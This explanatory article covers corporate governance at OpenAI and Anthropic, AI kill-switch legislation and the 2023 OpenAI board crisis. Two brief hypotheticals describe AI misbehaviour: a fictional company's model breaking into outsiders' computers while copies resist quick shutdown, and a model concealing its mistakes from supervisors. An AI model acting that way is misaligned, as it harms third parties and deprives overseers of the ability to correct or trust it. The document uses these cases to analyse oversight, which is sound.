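# Whether AI Companies Should Be Legally Required to Have Insulated Governance and Emergency Shutdown Mechanisms

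## What insulated governance and kill switches are

Insulated governance means giving some of a company's decisions to people its investors did not appoint. Two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each adopted a version of it, on the theory that a company that pursues only profit will make unsafe choices with powerful AI. An emergency shutdown mechanism is the technical ability and authority to stop an AI system's training or operation quickly. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require the largest developers to have such mechanisms. Legal scholars have debated for longer whether the state should require, or at least reward, insulated governance.

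### Who controls a company

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day, and it approves the largest decisions. Stockholders who dislike the company's course therefore usually replace directors rather than give orders, and the new directors can replace the chief executive.

Startups follow the same pattern with fewer people. Founders, investors or both usually hold control, and Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that this division lets people with different skills and appetites for risk trust one another enough to work together. Shareholders' control can differ from their share of ownership because some shares carry more votes than others. *Anthropic IPO*, in Financial Express, explains that people who buy Anthropic's publicly offered shares will have a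 claim on its financial success but no final say over general stockholder votes or over who fills most of the board. Weiss also distinguishes formal control, such as board seats and vetoes, from informal control, which comes from supplying the money, computing power or knowledge that a startup needs.

Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally (not enriching themselves at its expense) and carefully (informing themselves before they decide). Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the prevailing norm there as favouring stockholders' returns when safety and profit conflict. In practice, directors still have considerable discretion, because under the business judgment rule courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly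 and on reasonable information. A director who delays a product for safety reasons can also usually argue that an accident would have hurt the stockholders.

Weiss concludes that safety-minded directors face little risk from lawsuits. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that such directors have leeway but put more weight on the norms and practices that still push managers towards profit. These positions are compatible because the law usually lets directors choose safety without requiring it, and the people who can replace those directors mostly want returns. A company can also choose a legal form that changes its directors' duties. According to TIME, OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase stockholders' profits when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

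A well-run company may take a risk that the public would refuse, because its stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose that releasing a model a few months early would earn its developer $200 million but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, five times the gain. But if the whole company is worth $50 billion, the stockholders' expected loss is only $50 million, so the early release is a good bet for them.

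Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as a giant example. They add that AI has large positive externalities, in productivity and invention, so too much caution also harms people. Regulation is the usual remedy for negative externalities, but they doubt it will be enough for AI, which is the case for changing who makes decisions inside the company. They argue that regulators know less than the companies do, the industry may capture the regulators, research can move abroad, and a government in an arms race may itself be the most dangerous actor.

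### Guardians and the forms they take

Any such change needs a guardian, a person or body with the power to put the company's mission above its investors' returns. The term comes from a paper by Fried and Reiter of Harvard (2026). *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* calls guardians "agents without principals", meaning nobody can hold them to account. Four legal devices come up repeatedly in the debate, and not all of them create guardians.

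Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit corporation has the power to appoint a for-profit company's directors, so the company can sell shares to investors without giving them final control. OpenAI broadly works this way. The nonprofit has no stockholders and may not pay out its surplus to private individuals, and its directors usually choose their own successors.

A trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms direct. Most trusts benefit particular people, but a purpose trust furthers a stated aim. When the property is a special share with the power to elect directors, as with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees can shape the board without having a stake in the profits.

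A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its charter. This status changes directors' duties but not who chooses them. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public.

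For that reason, a PBC is not insulated governance on its own. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that the form relies on statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure, none of which would do much to stop a company that treated the public benefit as a pretext.

A board safety committee is a small group of directors responsible for safety questions. Some committees can only advise, while others can halt a release. In October 2026, Anthropic's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, as KSL reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*. Such a committee insulates decisions only if investors do not control who sits on it.

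Guardians seldom run anything themselves. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's trust elects and removes directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees wanted a new chief executive, they would have to find directors willing to appoint one.

Fried and Reiter call guardians fully insulated if investors cannot remove them, and partly insulated if a large enough majority of investors can. They classify OpenAI's guardians as fully insulated and Anthropic's as partly insulated. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, giving way to founders, investors and shareholding employees. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission. A clause that lets investors remove guardians makes them less likely to overreach but more likely to give way.

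It is hard to say how often either failure happens, because Fried and Reiter could find only three companies in which guardians could override investors whose interests sharply conflicted with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Any general claim about guardians, including a hopeful one, rests on very few cases.

### Two things called a kill switch

Fried and Reiter call the clause for removing Anthropic's guardians a "kill switch", while Anthropic calls it a "failsafe". A plainer name is "investor override", meaning a clause that lets a supermajority of stockholders (some fixed share well above half) end or change the guardians' powers. These stockholders need not be outside investors. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing to mean that its founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

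Almost everyone else uses "kill switch" to mean an emergency shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also authorise the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown. The company, not the government, would carry out the order, and could begin with a milder step than a full shutdown, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

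The ability to shut down an AI model and the legal authority to order a shutdown can exist separately. Congress had not yet acted on shutdowns when, on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises an essay by Rozenshtein that describes this power as a kill switch that the government already holds without any coherent standard for its use.

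Two further bills followed in September, one on standards for controlling AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and one called the AI Emergency Button Act (ITPro, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also issued an executive order for an expert panel on new AI safety measures. Chen (2026) described the order as a step towards a kill switch in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it unclear who would trigger such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

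The term "kill switch" can refer to an emergency shutdown, which stops an AI system, or to an investor override, which lets investors overrule the people responsible for restraining the company. Someone who wants more caution from AI companies will usually welcome the shutdown and distrust the override, so the statement that a company "has a kill switch" could be reassuring or alarming depending on which is meant.

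Insulated governance and emergency shutdown are separate mechanisms. Suppose a company called Larch sells access to a powerful model. A trust with no financial stake elects most of its board, but the charter lets the holders of three-quarters of the shares dissolve the trust, so Larch has an investor override. It has no emergency shutdown. Copies of the model run in the data centres of four cloud providers, and the engineers on duty can reach the copies at only one provider. One night the model starts breaking into outsiders' computers. The board votes within the hour to stop it, but shutting down all the copies takes three days.

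Suppose instead that Larch has an emergency shutdown but no investor override: its engineers can cut off every copy in ten minutes, and its charter contains no way to remove the trustees. Without the trust, the ten-minute procedure would still work, but the order to use it would have to come from executives who answer to a board that the investors elect, perhaps in the week before a large share sale. If Larch had both an emergency shutdown and an investor override, stockholders angry at the cost of a shutdown could dissolve the trust whose directors had ordered it.

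### Three questions for the law

Safeguards that companies adopt by choice may not be reliable, because a company may later weaken its own and its rivals may never adopt any. Fried and Reiter advise regulators not to count on most companies to install guardians voluntarily, at least not without an override that weakens them. They add that guardians at only one or two companies would achieve little, because competitors would rush to take whatever business those companies gave up. Shutdown capability may be different, since a developer has its own reasons to want control over its systems.

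Weiss would favour special governance structures as public policy only if they change what companies decide and do not destroy the value they exist to protect. Weiss thinks the best-known versions struggle to meet either condition. McDonnell and Rozenshtein are more open to the idea, though they worry that an impressive structure could lull regulators into doing less. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, has a similar worry about shutdown rules. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that a mandate could produce "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard and stopping there.

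Requiring these mechanisms could hurt both AI companies and their customers. Unusual governance can make it harder for a startup to raise money and hire, and Weiss thinks only a few elite companies have the bargaining power to withstand this. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt operations overnight at businesses that had built a model into their work.

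Views on these safeguards tend to fall into three groups. Some people would require them, and the strictest version that McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider would let only companies with an approved structure develop AI. Others would instead set binding rules for developers' conduct, regardless of who sits on their boards. Still others would leave structure to the companies, because they think founders and investors can judge what a particular business needs better than legislators can.

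A person can reach different conclusions about the two safeguards. Someone who opposes every mandate on boards can consistently support a duty to be able to shut a model down, because that duty is a rule about conduct. Someone who wants the law to require independent guardians may still object to letting a government official order a shutdown.

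## How OpenAI and Anthropic limit their investors' control

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell shares to investors without letting them choose most of the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints the entire board of the for-profit company. At Anthropic, a trust elects a majority of the board, and since the company's stock market listing in November 2026, its founders have held a special share that gives them more votes than all other stockholders combined on most other matters. The arrangements also differ in what the nonprofit and the trust can block, which interests the directors must weigh, and who can undo the arrangement.

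### OpenAI's capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no investors and a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) likens this to a contract with California and Delaware, in which OpenAI committed itself to the mission in return for tax exemption and the other advantages of a nonprofit. When courts in either state decide whether an organisation has kept to its founding documents, they can consider its leaders' public statements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2019 that the goal was to make sure AGI went well for the world, not to be the ones who built it.

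By 2019, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. They created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept ultimate control. Investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their investment, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit. If the cap were ten times the investment, for example, someone who invested $50 million could receive at most $500 million. If that stake produced $2 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $1.5 billion.

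For most of the company's life, the profit cap would do little to make investors more patient about safety, because an investor far below the cap wants more profit as much as any other investor does. That incentive disappears only once the investor reaches the cap. The cap mainly determined who would benefit if AGI turned out to be enormously profitable. Restraint on day-to-day decisions had to come from the nonprofit's directors.

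The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit chose their own successors, without a vote by investors. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary outright, so its board could block any decision and did not need a list of vetoes. It could also dismiss the chief executive, as it briefly did in November 2023. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which every investor and employee saw, stated that its duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Directors therefore did not have to balance profit against the mission.

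Investors could not end this arrangement. The nonprofit could reorganise the business, but only in ways consistent with its own legal purpose, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California enforce. On paper, this arrangement put the mission further ahead of investors than any later structure at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI's leaders considered ending the nonprofit's control in late 2024, but after a public dispute they announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025 a public benefit corporation replaced the capped-profit company, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new corporation's stock.

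The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI but appoints all of its directors. In an ordinary company, the owners of the other 74% could outvote it every time, but the Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. When OpenAI announced its plan in May 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, noted that the company had not explained whether its own nonprofit would own most of the shares. Frazier thought the power to appoint and remove directors also mattered, because without that power the people responsible for the mission might have little means of enforcing it.

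The stake still gives the Foundation a financial interest in the company's success. Its directors may not keep the gains, but the Foundation has more to spend on charity when the company's shares rise, so a costly product delay also costs the Foundation money. Investors' profits are no longer capped. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received everything above the cap, whereas it now shares in all gains in proportion to its holding. Former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and others who wrote to the attorneys general had objected to removing the cap.

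Stockholders other than the Foundation have a limited right to remove OpenAI's directors, but they cannot choose the replacements. If they removed a director for delaying a profitable model, the Foundation could appoint someone who held the same view. The threat of removal might still influence a director who wanted to keep the seat. Fried and Reiter nonetheless describe OpenAI's guardians as fully insulated, because the guardians are the Foundation's own directors, whom investors cannot remove.

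#### What OpenAI's directors must weigh

OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial returns, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit. Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight each should get. A board could spend an extra $1 billion on safety testing or on growth, and claim either way to have struck a balance. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over the balance, so a member of the public who thought the directors had given safety too little weight could not.

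For OpenAI, this general rule protects the mission less than the 2019 operating agreement, which put the mission above profit in every decision. Its new charter restores that priority for safety and security matters, on which the directors may consider only the mission. They may weigh investors' returns when setting the price of a subscription, for example, but not when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

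Many decisions fall between those two. A price cut that triples the number of users also triples the number of people who could misuse a model, and a launch date determines how long testers have to examine it. The directors would usually be the first to decide whether such a decision involved safety and security. The rule's scope therefore depends on how broadly they are willing to interpret it, and so on whom the Foundation appoints.

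The mission also covers more than safety. Frazier summarises it as building safe AI and spreading its benefits as widely and evenly as possible. A decision about who gets access to a valuable model, and at what price, directly affects how widely the benefits spread but may have nothing to do with security. The directors can now balance the mission against profit when making such decisions. Hedley warned in May 2025 that OpenAI's legally enforceable duty to put the public's interest above profit would not automatically survive the change. The October charter kept that priority for safety and security, but his objection still applies to the rest of the mission.

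#### The committee that can halt a release

The Foundation's strongest specific power over products belongs to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

A developer typically writes such thresholds in advance, deciding which dangerous abilities to test for, how much of each to tolerate, and what protections to add above that level. Someone then tests the finished model and compares the results with the policy. Thresholds cannot cover dangers that nobody foresaw. Suppose a new model passes every test for helping with weapons and hacking, but the testers notice that it sometimes hides its mistakes from its supervisors. If no threshold covers concealment, the policy permits the release, but the SSC could still stop it.

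The committee belongs to the Foundation, so its authority does not come from the company whose product it may delay. But halting a release differs from an emergency shutdown. A halt keeps a new model from customers, though engineers may already be running it inside the company. Stopping a model that thousands of businesses use every day is also technically harder than postponing a launch.

Investors cannot vote to abolish these arrangements. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI tried in 2025 to curb its guardians' power and found it difficult because it had started as a nonprofit supervised by two states. They also observe that OpenAI had a nonprofit board before it took investors' money, so it never deliberately chose guardians for a company with investors.

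### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, deliberately chose who would oversee their company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share of Class T stock, which exists to elect directors. The share carries no right to profits, so the trust, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, does not grow richer when the company does. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a trustee who falls out with the others could soon be replaced.

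A pseudonymous commentator on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, went through the charter that was in force shortly before the company went public. The board had seven seats:

- The common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.
- The preferred stockholders, who are investors with extra financial rights, elected Yasmin Razavi.
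- The trust elected four directors. Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and, by loops's process of elimination, Chris Liddell occupied three of these seats, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026.

The empty seat left the trust without a majority. With six directors, the trust's three appointees could at best tie with the other three. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie as long as he was a director with no conflict of interest in the vote, so his side would have won such a split. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat, and loops urged it to do so.

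Under earlier versions of the charter, even a full set of four trust directors could not always act alone. Certain matters, listed in a private agreement, required the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investor-elected director. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so on those matters the trust's appointees needed Razavi or one of the Amodeis to join them.

That rule was no longer in the charter by October 2026, so the often-repeated comparison of 57% with 61% no longer describes the company. The investor-elected director kept a narrower power. If the company issued certain new stock without her approval, such as under a new employee share option plan, provisions protecting existing holders against dilution would take effect. loops thought a private agreement on investors' rights probably gave her other powers too.

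The trust itself had few vetoes. Anthropic had to notify it in advance of some major steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. The notice gave the trustees time to persuade the directors they had elected, or to replace them, before the step was taken, but it did not let the trustees block the step themselves.

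Other stockholders could not take away the trust's share by an ordinary vote, because converting the Class T stock into common stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The charter contained no other way to override the trust, so loops concluded that the investor override must be in the trust's own documents.

### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic filed its offering documents on October 26, 2026 and began trading on November 19. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Selling so many shares would normally give the buyers considerable voting power, but Anthropic avoided this by separating votes from profits. It has five classes of stock, which its filing and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*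 describe as follows.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own, called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
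| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The main novelty is the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on questions that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the share. While all seven co-founders remain, any four can therefore carry a general stockholder vote, even if every public investor votes the other way.

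The listing brought in many new owners and moved power from the old investors to the founders. Before the listing, the preferred stockholders could fill one board seat. Now the founders can outvote all other stockholders on every seat that does not belong to the trust.

Contracts further limit some investors' control. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12%, that Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities, and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The Google term carries no votes, but Anthropic has good reason to meet the targets if it needs the money.

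#### Whether the trust fully controls its fourth seat

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) states that the trust's share lets it elect four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* instead states that the trust elects three directors by itself, the other stockholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. Under this arrangement, nobody can appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

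HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so its account deserves less weight than the charter would, but it fits with two better-sourced facts. Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, which allows for an exception. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a 2026 Reuters story in The Standard, reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", meaning one in which a single holder or group has the main say over the board.

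If HeadTopics is right, the trust and the founders are each sure of only three of the seven seats, and each side could refuse the other's candidate for the seventh. A long disagreement might leave that seat empty, which would favour the chief executive if the listed company has kept the old tie-breaking rule. The trust and the founders would share control under this arrangement, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the trust controls a majority of the board.

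On either account, Anthropic's structure clearly keeps outside investors from running the company. It is less clear that people with no financial stake have the final say, because the founders own a great deal of Anthropic's stock. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but until they do, they stand to gain or lose far more from changes in the share price than any trustee does.

#### What Anthropic's directors must weigh

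The Delaware balancing rule that applies to OpenAI also applies to Anthropic. Anthropic summarises its duties as a single balancing test for the whole business, whereas OpenAI's charter excludes investors' returns from the balance on questions of safety or security. Anthropic's directors can rely on the rule for protection whether they favour a cautious release or a faster one.

Anthropic has warned investors in its prospectus that pursuing the public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts stockholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit. Stockholders who bought shares after reading this would struggle to claim they were surprised. But the warning does not oblige the directors to make such sacrifices. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly, according to HeadTopics.

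According to loops, the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, both held trust seats, so investors appointed neither of them. However, the committee is part of Anthropic's board, whereas OpenAI's SSC belongs to the nonprofit above the OpenAI company.

#### Who can change the mission or the structure

The stated public benefit is part of Anthropic's charter, so weakening it would require an amendment. According to Anthropic, the trust's Class T stock does not vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, which suggests that the trustees could not vote down an amendment. But under Delaware law the board has to propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. If directors loyal to the trust formed a majority, they could block an amendment by refusing to propose it.

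The trust therefore has an indirect veto, but only while its directors vote together. If HeadTopics's account of the seventh seat is correct, even that veto could depend on a director whom the founders had approved. The founders can also defeat an amendment in a general stockholder vote with their 50.1%. A separate right for the trustees to refuse a change of mission would be much stronger than either of these checks, but Anthropic's summary of the Class T share leaves open whether they have one.

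The Standard reports that if the trust's Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. But they would answer to a different owner, and their balancing duty would give a new majority wide discretion to change the company's direction.

The founders eventually lose their special votes if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the company redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The founders would therefore keep their special votes for about eighteen months after their number fell below three. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer of the public shares could not replace all the directors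 at once.

From then on, the trust would have no rival of comparable strength. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point, but he thinks it is suited to good corporate governance and not particularly to AI safety.

### The two companies compared

| | OpenAI, 2019 | OpenAI, since October 2025 | Anthropic, since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors and control the for-profit company | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects a majority, though HeadTopics reports a condition on one seat; the founders can decide the other three |
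| What the guardians can block | Anything, through outright control | Releases and other unsafe steps, through the SSC; other decisions, through appointments | Mostly what the directors they elect are willing to block |
| What the directors must weigh | The mission before profit | Only the mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance | A balance of returns, affected people and the public benefit |
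| The guardians' financial interest | Profits above the investors' cap | 26% of the stock | None |
| Who can undo it | Not investors; the nonprofit, within its legal purpose | Not investors; the Foundation, under the supervision of two states | A large enough majority of stockholders, through the investor override |

Outsiders could verify only part of the Anthropic column before the listing, because several of the documents behind it were private. loops called on the company to publish the two most important and thought it might do so as part of the offering. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its October filing, according to Rijo, and anyone who wants the exact terms should start there. These were the documents that remained unpublished in early October 2026:

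- The trust agreement, which governs the trustees and presumably contains the exact terms of the investor override.
- The voting agreement, which the trust appears to have signed and which could commit it to electing certain directors.
- The investors' rights agreement, which may give investors a say over particular decisions.
- The list of matters that once needed the approval of 61% of the directors or the investor-elected director.

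## Why formal control can give way to investors, founders and staff

The charters of OpenAI and Anthropic determine who elects the directors and who can block a decision, but they cannot make anyone invest in the company, sell it computing power or keep working there. The standard critique of guardians is that people who can withhold money, computing power or labor will usually get their way, so the guardians will underuse their powers. Fried and Reiter add that a company has no good way to reward guardians for resisting. It can pay a manager for higher profits, but a benefit to humanity is too open-ended to measure and pay for.

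Guardians can give way even when they are neither weak nor insincere. In an example from Weiss, a guardian who cares only about society controls a startup that is nearly out of cash and depends on one investor, who cares only about profit. An extra safety feature would raise the product's net value to society (its benefits minus its harms) by 10 units but make it less profitable. The investor threatens to cut off funding unless the startup releases the product at once, without the feature. The guardian gives way because society would get nothing, a net value of zero, if the startup closed.

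| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | The guardian's choice without the threat | The guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Let the startup close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

The guardian gives in only in the last row, where an imperfect product worth 5 is better than none. A guardian who refused every avoidable risk would be immune to the threat but, as Weiss points out, would also deprive society of products that do more good than harm. The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. An investor who has already put billions into a company would lose them by letting it fail, so in practice much depends on which side could better withstand a collapse and whether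 anyone else would provide funding.

### Where the leverage comes from

Venture capitalists usually fund a startup in stages, and before each stage they can ask for changes. The startup can look elsewhere, but new investors will wonder why the existing ones, who know it best, declined to continue. Even without a board seat, an investor in this position could demand the early release of an unsafe product. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic give Google similar leverage.

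Frontier developers also depend on their suppliers of computing power, because few companies can provide as much as they need. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier, and observers believe that much of its investment took the form of credits for its cloud service. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

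A partner like this may care less about the return on its shares than about getting early access to the technology or a large customer for its data centres. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms in which only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones. Limiting such an investor's profits, as OpenAI's cap did, would not remove its reasons to hurry. But Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Its share price fell on the news of Altman's dismissal, so it could not have abandoned OpenAI without harming itself.

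Founders have leverage because early investors often back a team more than a product. A well-known founder attracts money, staff and customers, and may understand the technology better than anyone else. If that person leaves, the investors may own a company worth little. Guardians who dismiss such a founder do not remove this leverage, since the founder can then invite everyone else to follow.

#### Employees who own shares

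The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the idea of "amoral drift" in 2017 to explain why listed companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company at a premium, planning to raise its profits by polluting. Each shareholder may dislike pollution but sells anyway, because they own too few shares to affect the outcome and feel no responsibility for it. The directors expect this, so they have the company pollute first to keep the share price up and the bidder away.

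Hart and Zingales suggested moving power from shareholders to a protected board or a controlling owner, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies were guarding against the wrong people. Neither had many public shareholders at the time, but both had employees and suppliers who owned shares and could cripple the company by leaving. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they have both an investor's interest in profit and a worker's or supplier's power to stop the work.

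Employees who own shares have more reason to accept risk than those on a fixed salary, who would lose their jobs if the company collapsed and gain little if its value tripled. An employee with a large shareholding would gain a fortune if the value tripled, and a skilled AI researcher could quickly find another job if the company collapsed. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

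One remedy would be to give employees more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer when it has accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted from the company's mission would be a poor judge, so the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust instead. Another problem is that these awards usually pay out after about three years, while the worst effects of today's research might take decades to appear. Paying people entirely in cash would avoid the problem, but startups seldom have enough, and few lenders will accept lower returns for the sake of a startup's mission.

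### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Fried and Reiter use press reports to reconstruct what followed.

At noon on Friday, November 17, all the other directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company's equity, learned of the decision moments before the public. It said it remained committed to OpenAI and began privately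 pressing for Altman's return.

By Saturday, other investors, led by Thrive Capital, were doing the same, and OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not include letting the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff, the four remaining directors called Altman's removal the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

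On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

The board gave way on November 22, and Altman returned as chief executive. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him. Microsoft soon gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, but gave it up in July 2024 amid scrutiny from competition authorities. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

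OpenAI's directors kept all their legal powers that week, including the power to leave Altman dismissed. But Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If 700 employees had moved there, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff while much the same work continued at Microsoft, where it had no say. The guardian in Weiss's example can at least stop a harmful product by letting the startup close, but OpenAI's directors could not count on stopping the work that way.

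Money may explain why so many employees signed. Investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering marking down their own holdings to zero. The Harvard Law Review chapter presents this as informed speculation, though, and employees had other reasons to object to the sudden loss of a chief executive. In May 2026, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI brought by Elon Musk, an early funder of the company. He said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. He also valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Both loyalty to the company and concern for his own wealth would have led him to sign.

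Less than a year later, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left, according to Caputo's *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). In May 2024, Toner and McCauley generalized from their experience in an Economist essay with a headline saying that AI firms "mustn't govern themselves". They noted the loss of senior safety staff after Altman's return. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, published a reply four days later. Fried and Reiter instead read the episode as one in which guardians did too much.

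### The attempt to end nonprofit control

In late 2024, pressure on OpenAI came from prospective investors. The company raised $6.6 billion on the condition that it change its structure and remove the profit cap within two years, according to a Reuters report that Weiss quotes. The Japanese investor SoftBank had also made new funding conditional on replacing the capped-profit company with an uncapped one, according to another Reuters report, which Fried and Reiter cite.

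In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for a "significant" shareholding.

In April 2025, a group that included AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates sent the attorneys general of Delaware and California an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, urging them to block OpenAI's restructuring. The letter said the plan would remove most or all of the safeguards that OpenAI itself had called important. Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring.

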